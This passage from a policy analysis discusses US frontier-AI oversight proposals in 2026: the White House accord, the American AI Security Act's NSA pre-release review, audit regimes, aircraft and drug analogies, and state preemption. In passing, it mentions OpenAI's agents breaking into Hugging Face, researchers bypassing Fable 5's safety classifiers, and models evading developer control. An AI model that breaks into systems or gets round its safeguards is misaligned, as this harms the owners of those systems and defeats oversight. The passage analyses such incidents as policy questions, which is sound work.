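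Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They warned that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise an excessive response to the next alarm. The export controls on Fable 5 came 17 days after their article. By then Trump had signed the order, but officials were still designing the review framework, so the episode supports their warning but doesn't show that the May draft would have prevented the controls.

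### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and keep it from breaking into outside systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work.
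3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The 2023 commitments already included outside testing but not a board committee. A committee could help when a safety team wants to delay a product and the company's managers don't.

The second and third layers both depend on the first. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the accord's text, under which the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". An auditor could have confirmed on 9 June that Fable 5's classifiers were working as designed without knowing about the Amazon researchers' bypass. The accord would be stronger if auditors also had to judge whether the controls were good enough.

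The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Cato Institute objects that nobody knows which agency should judge whether companies keep such promises, or what would count as breaking them. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a false public promise as a deceptive business practice, but only if the promise is specific enough to be judged false.

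### Which cases led to which rules

Politicians often cite the latest incident when they propose a rule, but many of the ideas predate it. In the U.S. Congress that ended in January 2025, senators introduced a bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, to create a review body in the Commerce Department. Mythos later increased support for such ideas.

| Measure | Likely origin | Evidence for the link |
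|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Mythos Preview | Reported by the press and outside experts |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July: companies must be able to shut advanced systems down | OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face | Documented |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July: licensed auditors and a power to suspend | The Fable 5 suspension, for the power to suspend | Inferred from the similarity |
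| White House accord, 29 September | Break-ins during companies' own tests | Inferred from the clause on hacking |
| American AI Security Act, 10 November: compulsory NSA review | Mythos Preview | Documented in its sponsor's earlier statement |
| Anthropic's draft bill, autumn: only a judge can suspend a model | The Fable 5 suspension | Inferred from the content |

Fable 5 cannot have influenced the June order, because Anthropic released the model a week later. There is a good case that Mythos did. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) were already discussing how Mythos had changed the administration's view of AI risk on the 8 May podcast *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*.

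The clearest statement from a legislator came from Gottheimer (2026) on the day Trump signed the order. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, he cited Anthropic's handling of Mythos as proof that responsible companies will work with the government, but argued that nobody can count on every company to do so. Five months later, he introduced the American AI Security Act.

The Kill Switch Act is just as clearly linked to the Hugging Face incident. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, presents the bill as a response to it. The accord's promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" probably has the same origin. Infosecurity Magazine connects the promise with incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, none of which involved the bypass of Fable 5.

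Court rulings can also turn a single case into a general rule. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic has won only part of its court fight over the Pentagon's supply-chain label. One court permanently struck down an important designation, finding that it violated both the Constitution and the required procedure. But an appeals court let a second designation stand, so the Pentagon can still remove Anthropic's products from its systems. Neither ruling settles whether export controls can take a model off the market.

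### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the bill with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. MeriTalk describes the procedure:

1. The Commerce Department, working with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, writes regulations for "covered foundation models".
2. Before first releasing a covered model, or deploying it after substantial modifications, the developer gives the NSA access to it. The developer also hands over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.
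3. The NSA has 30 days to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The government can extend the review by up to 30 days.
4. The developer can generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.
5. If the government fails to finish in time, the developer may deploy the model anyway.

The bill is broader than the June order, whose threshold is based only on hacking skill. It would also move the definition of a covered model into regulations, which agencies normally publish and open to comment, so developers might finally be able to read the standard. But it would give the NSA, which measures models under the order, much more power by letting it decide what companies have to change before selling a model.

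The deadline protects developers from an agency that never answers. It also means a dangerous model could go on sale because the NSA was short of staff. Reviewing eight leading models a year for 60 days each would take 480 days, so the agency would often be reviewing two at once, before counting modified versions. Officials about to miss a deadline might also issue sweeping recommendations on the last day to avoid losing their say. Requiring them to give technical reasons for each recommendation would make that harder.

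### Fable 5 under the Act

If the bill had been law when Fable 5 was ready on 9 June, a 30-day review would have ended on 9 July, and an extended one on 8 August. The model actually came back from its suspension on 1 July, so even the shorter review would have kept it from the public longer than the suspension did. Anthropic could have avoided the delay by submitting a nearly finished version by 10 May, or by 10 April to allow for an extension.

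The NSA would almost certainly have found the dangerous ability, since the model without safeguards turned Firefox flaws into working exploits in most attempts. The agency would probably also have found some way past the safeguards, because UK AISI needed only a few hours to get answers to single hacking questions.

A review team could miss the particular bypass that Amazon's researchers reported. Suppose an expert has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it in any hour of trying. Ten reviewers working 160 hours each over a month would have about a 55% chance of finding it. If 2,000 equally skilled people each tried for an hour a day after launch, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them would find it within three days. These numbers are invented, and most users are much less skilled than NSA staff, but hundreds of millions of users can make more attempts in days than a review team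 can make in weeks.

A person close to Anthropic said the government tested and approved Fable 5 before launch. If so, officials had already tried this kind of review and were still surprised three days later.

A compulsory review could still have helped by settling how to handle bypasses in general. The NSA might have recommended a wider cyber classifier, which Anthropic eventually added to get the model restored. If that classifier had been in place from the start, the Amazon researchers might not have obtained anything that worried officials.

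The bill would have been much less useful after launch. Its review comes before deployment, and MeriTalk mentions no power to withdraw a model already on sale, so officials might have used export controls again. The bill could also have delayed the repair, because Anthropic would have had to wait up to 30 or 60 days to deploy a new classifier if it counted as a substantial modification. Congress could avoid this by letting developers tighten safeguards immediately and reserving review for changes that add abilities or loosen restrictions.

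### Compulsory review or voluntary cooperation

Gottheimer argues mainly that a voluntary scheme misses the companies most likely to need checking. He adds that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures aligned with Trump's movement agree with Gottheimer that testing of advanced models should be mandatory, and they asked for it days before the cancelled signing.

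Events since then have supported their argument. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI, which had no legal power to require access.

Opponents reply that a delay would help China. It would, but only to a limited extent, because a developer can keep training its next model while the government reviews the last one. For the model under review, a 30-day delay would use up a seventh to a quarter of the 4-to-7-month lead that UK AISI found over Chinese open-weight models on hacking tasks. The objection would be stronger if that lead shrank to a few weeks, or if reviews regularly overran.

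Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, have proposed a voluntary period in which CAISI could "kick the tires" of a new model. A voluntary scheme avoids the need for a new law, which is useful because the executive branch lacks clear authority to require vetting, as Rozenshtein and colleagues discussed in May. Officials can also change their tests without rewriting a regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) sees the companies' voluntary commitments as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but thinks important questions remain.

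The Cato Institute, which published Londono's article, also published the sharpest objection to this approach. The objection is that companies facing an undefined set of possible sanctions are not negotiating freely. Officials can get what they want through pressure while telling the public that the agreement was voluntary. Compulsory review would at least let a company see what the law requires, provided Congress also limited what officials could do outside that review.

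### Audits without government approval

Audits let outsiders check a developer without giving an official the power to approve each release. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have required audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act in July.

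Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess companies' practices and their responses to risks. Companies usually wouldn't need permission to release a model, but the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

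Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico obtained in the autumn, would restrict the government much more. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers periodically and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency could halt the model's development, release or internal use.

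The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries. It would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. On the public evidence, the June bypass of Fable 5 would not have come close to meeting these conditions, so the company's own rule would have kept its model on sale. A threshold that high could prevent political misuse of the power, but it would also leave officials unable to stop a model likely to cause, say, $500 million in damage.

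Anthropic defends the draft as "sensible policies" that it has promoted since June. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that companies could pay their own evaluators. The draft forbids linking the payment to the result, but an evaluator who delivers a damaging report may still lose the next contract. A government could deal with this by charging developers a fee and assigning the evaluators itself.

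State legislators have been working on the same problems:

- Illinois SB 315 brings outside audits into the state's oversight of frontier developers.
- California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits, which gives them a reason to take part but could leave victims worse off if a certifier is careless.
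- California's AB 1405, from the same year, concerned the auditors. It would have had them enrol with the state, followed rules against conflicts of interest and given people a way to report misconduct.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah's legislators are considering whether to make audits compulsory and how to handle auditors whom companies choose and pay. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, told the same panel that lawmakers first have to define what an audit would measure. He is right that this comes first. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company ran the tests it promised, but judging whether those tests were adequate takes the same scarce skills as a government review.

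Audits also follow a schedule that doesn't match when models are released. If a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, three or four will do so between half-yearly audits. Audits are therefore better suited to checking a company's security, record-keeping and monitoring, which change more slowly, than to deciding whether one model is ready.

### Aircraft and drugs

Drug approval became the usual comparison after Kevin Hassett said in May that AI models should be proven safe "just like an FDA drug." Aircraft certification is the other obvious one. Both systems work because officials can examine and measure a product that changes little, and can act if they turn out to be wrong.

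| | Aircraft | Drug | AI model on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays stable | The approved design | The compound and how the company makes it | The weights, until the next update; safeguards, connected tools and known attacks can change within days |
| What officials can measure | Structural strength, failure rates and behaviour in flight | Benefits and side effects in trial patients | Success on test tasks, and resistance to the attacks that testers tried |
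| What officials can reverse | They can ground the fleet | They can stop sales, but cannot undo harm to patients | The developer can switch it off within hours, but cannot undo an attack or recall published weights |

Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can design to that target because they can test parts separately and draw on decades of experience. Unlike mechanical wear, people attacking an AI model deliberately look for ways around its safeguards, so a bypass rate from last month's tests may be useless once somebody publishes a new technique.

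Compulsory approval did not prevent two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The US aviation authority had relied partly on Boeing's own staff to certify the aircraft, which it grounded for 20 months after the crashes. The NSA would similarly depend on developers for information, so a legal power to approve models would achieve little without access to the records behind their claims.

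Drug regulators approve a product for particular uses and weigh its benefits against its risks for the patients who would use it, but a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses. A risk that is acceptable for a medical researcher may be unacceptable for an anonymous user, so a single verdict on the whole model is hard to justify. Drug review also has a usual target of about ten months, which is long enough for six AI models to take the lead in turn.

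Even drug trials miss rare harms. A trial of 3,000 patients has only about a 26% chance of showing a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after approval, and they can add warnings or restrict a drug's use without banning it. This part of the comparison transfers well to AI, since some bypasses and misbehaviour will appear only when many people use a model.

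The 30-day deadline in Gottheimer's bill closely resembles a rule in drug law. A company can generally begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying, unless the regulator objects. But that rule covers closely supervised trials with selected patients, and a company cannot put a drug on the market just because officials missed a deadline. A cautious version of the bill would similarly let the developer release the model only to vetted partners if the NSA ran out of time, and the public would wait until the review was finished.

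### The dispute over state laws

Federal preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Technology companies want it because California, New York and other states have acted before Congress. Schruers argues that differing rules and definitions are especially costly for small firms. An economist at his trade group, CCIA, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

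The cost to small firms is a weaker argument against state laws on frontier models than against state AI laws in general. SB 53's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which can afford to file a report in more than one state.

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without a statute. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement claiming that some state AI laws already conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, says the president has no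 authority to eliminate state laws. His group also denies that the commission can do so.

Congress does have that power but has been reluctant to use it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would have frozen state laws on developing frontier models for three years, while allowing states to regulate models after deployment. The House Democrats' AI commission came out against the draft within hours, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states later opposed the freeze.

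One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who calls three years "a lifetime in AI". In February the White House had written to Utah's Senate majority leader opposing Fiefia's own frontier AI bill as "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed a federal floor that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force.

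Under a federal floor, someone would have to decide which law is stricter. Suppose the federal law required a report on any break-in by an AI agent within five days, and a state required one within 24 hours, but only if somebody was hurt. The state's deadline would be stricter, but its definition of a reportable break-in would cover fewer cases. Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by requiring that each duty be compared separately, so that the federal definition and the state's deadline could both apply.

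### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes.

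If every Democrat voted in favour, an AI bill would therefore need 4 Republican senators to pass, and 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Sponsors have to plan for a veto because Trump rejects binding rules and has called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax".

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice group 80,000 Hours and favours much stricter regulation, thinks some narrower measures might win enough support anyway. His examples include protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reports to Congress and requirements for shutting systems down. He also suggests putting money for CAISI into a bill that the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Funding CAISI would be one of the most useful steps for overseeing individual models, because every proposal for compulsory review depends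 on a capable testing body.

Congress can also hold hearings without the president's signature. Committees could ask officials under oath what evidence they had against Fable 5, or ask companies which test results they left unpublished. The answers would help legislators decide whether the main weakness in June was that the government lacked a legal power or that it used its existing powers poorly.

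A general power to block releases is less likely to become law. In September, Senate majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would include this power. A company could challenge the government's decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also require developers to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their models, and it would override state AI laws. Support from Thune and Cruz would make a Senate majority much easier to find, but many Democrats would object to overriding the states.

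Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Losing Obernolte might make the bill more popular with Democrats but make it harder to get the votes to override a veto.

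Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so Gottheimer would have to reintroduce his. At the panel on 1 December, Butler did not expect a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident of one either. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his own bill in the Utah legislature next session.
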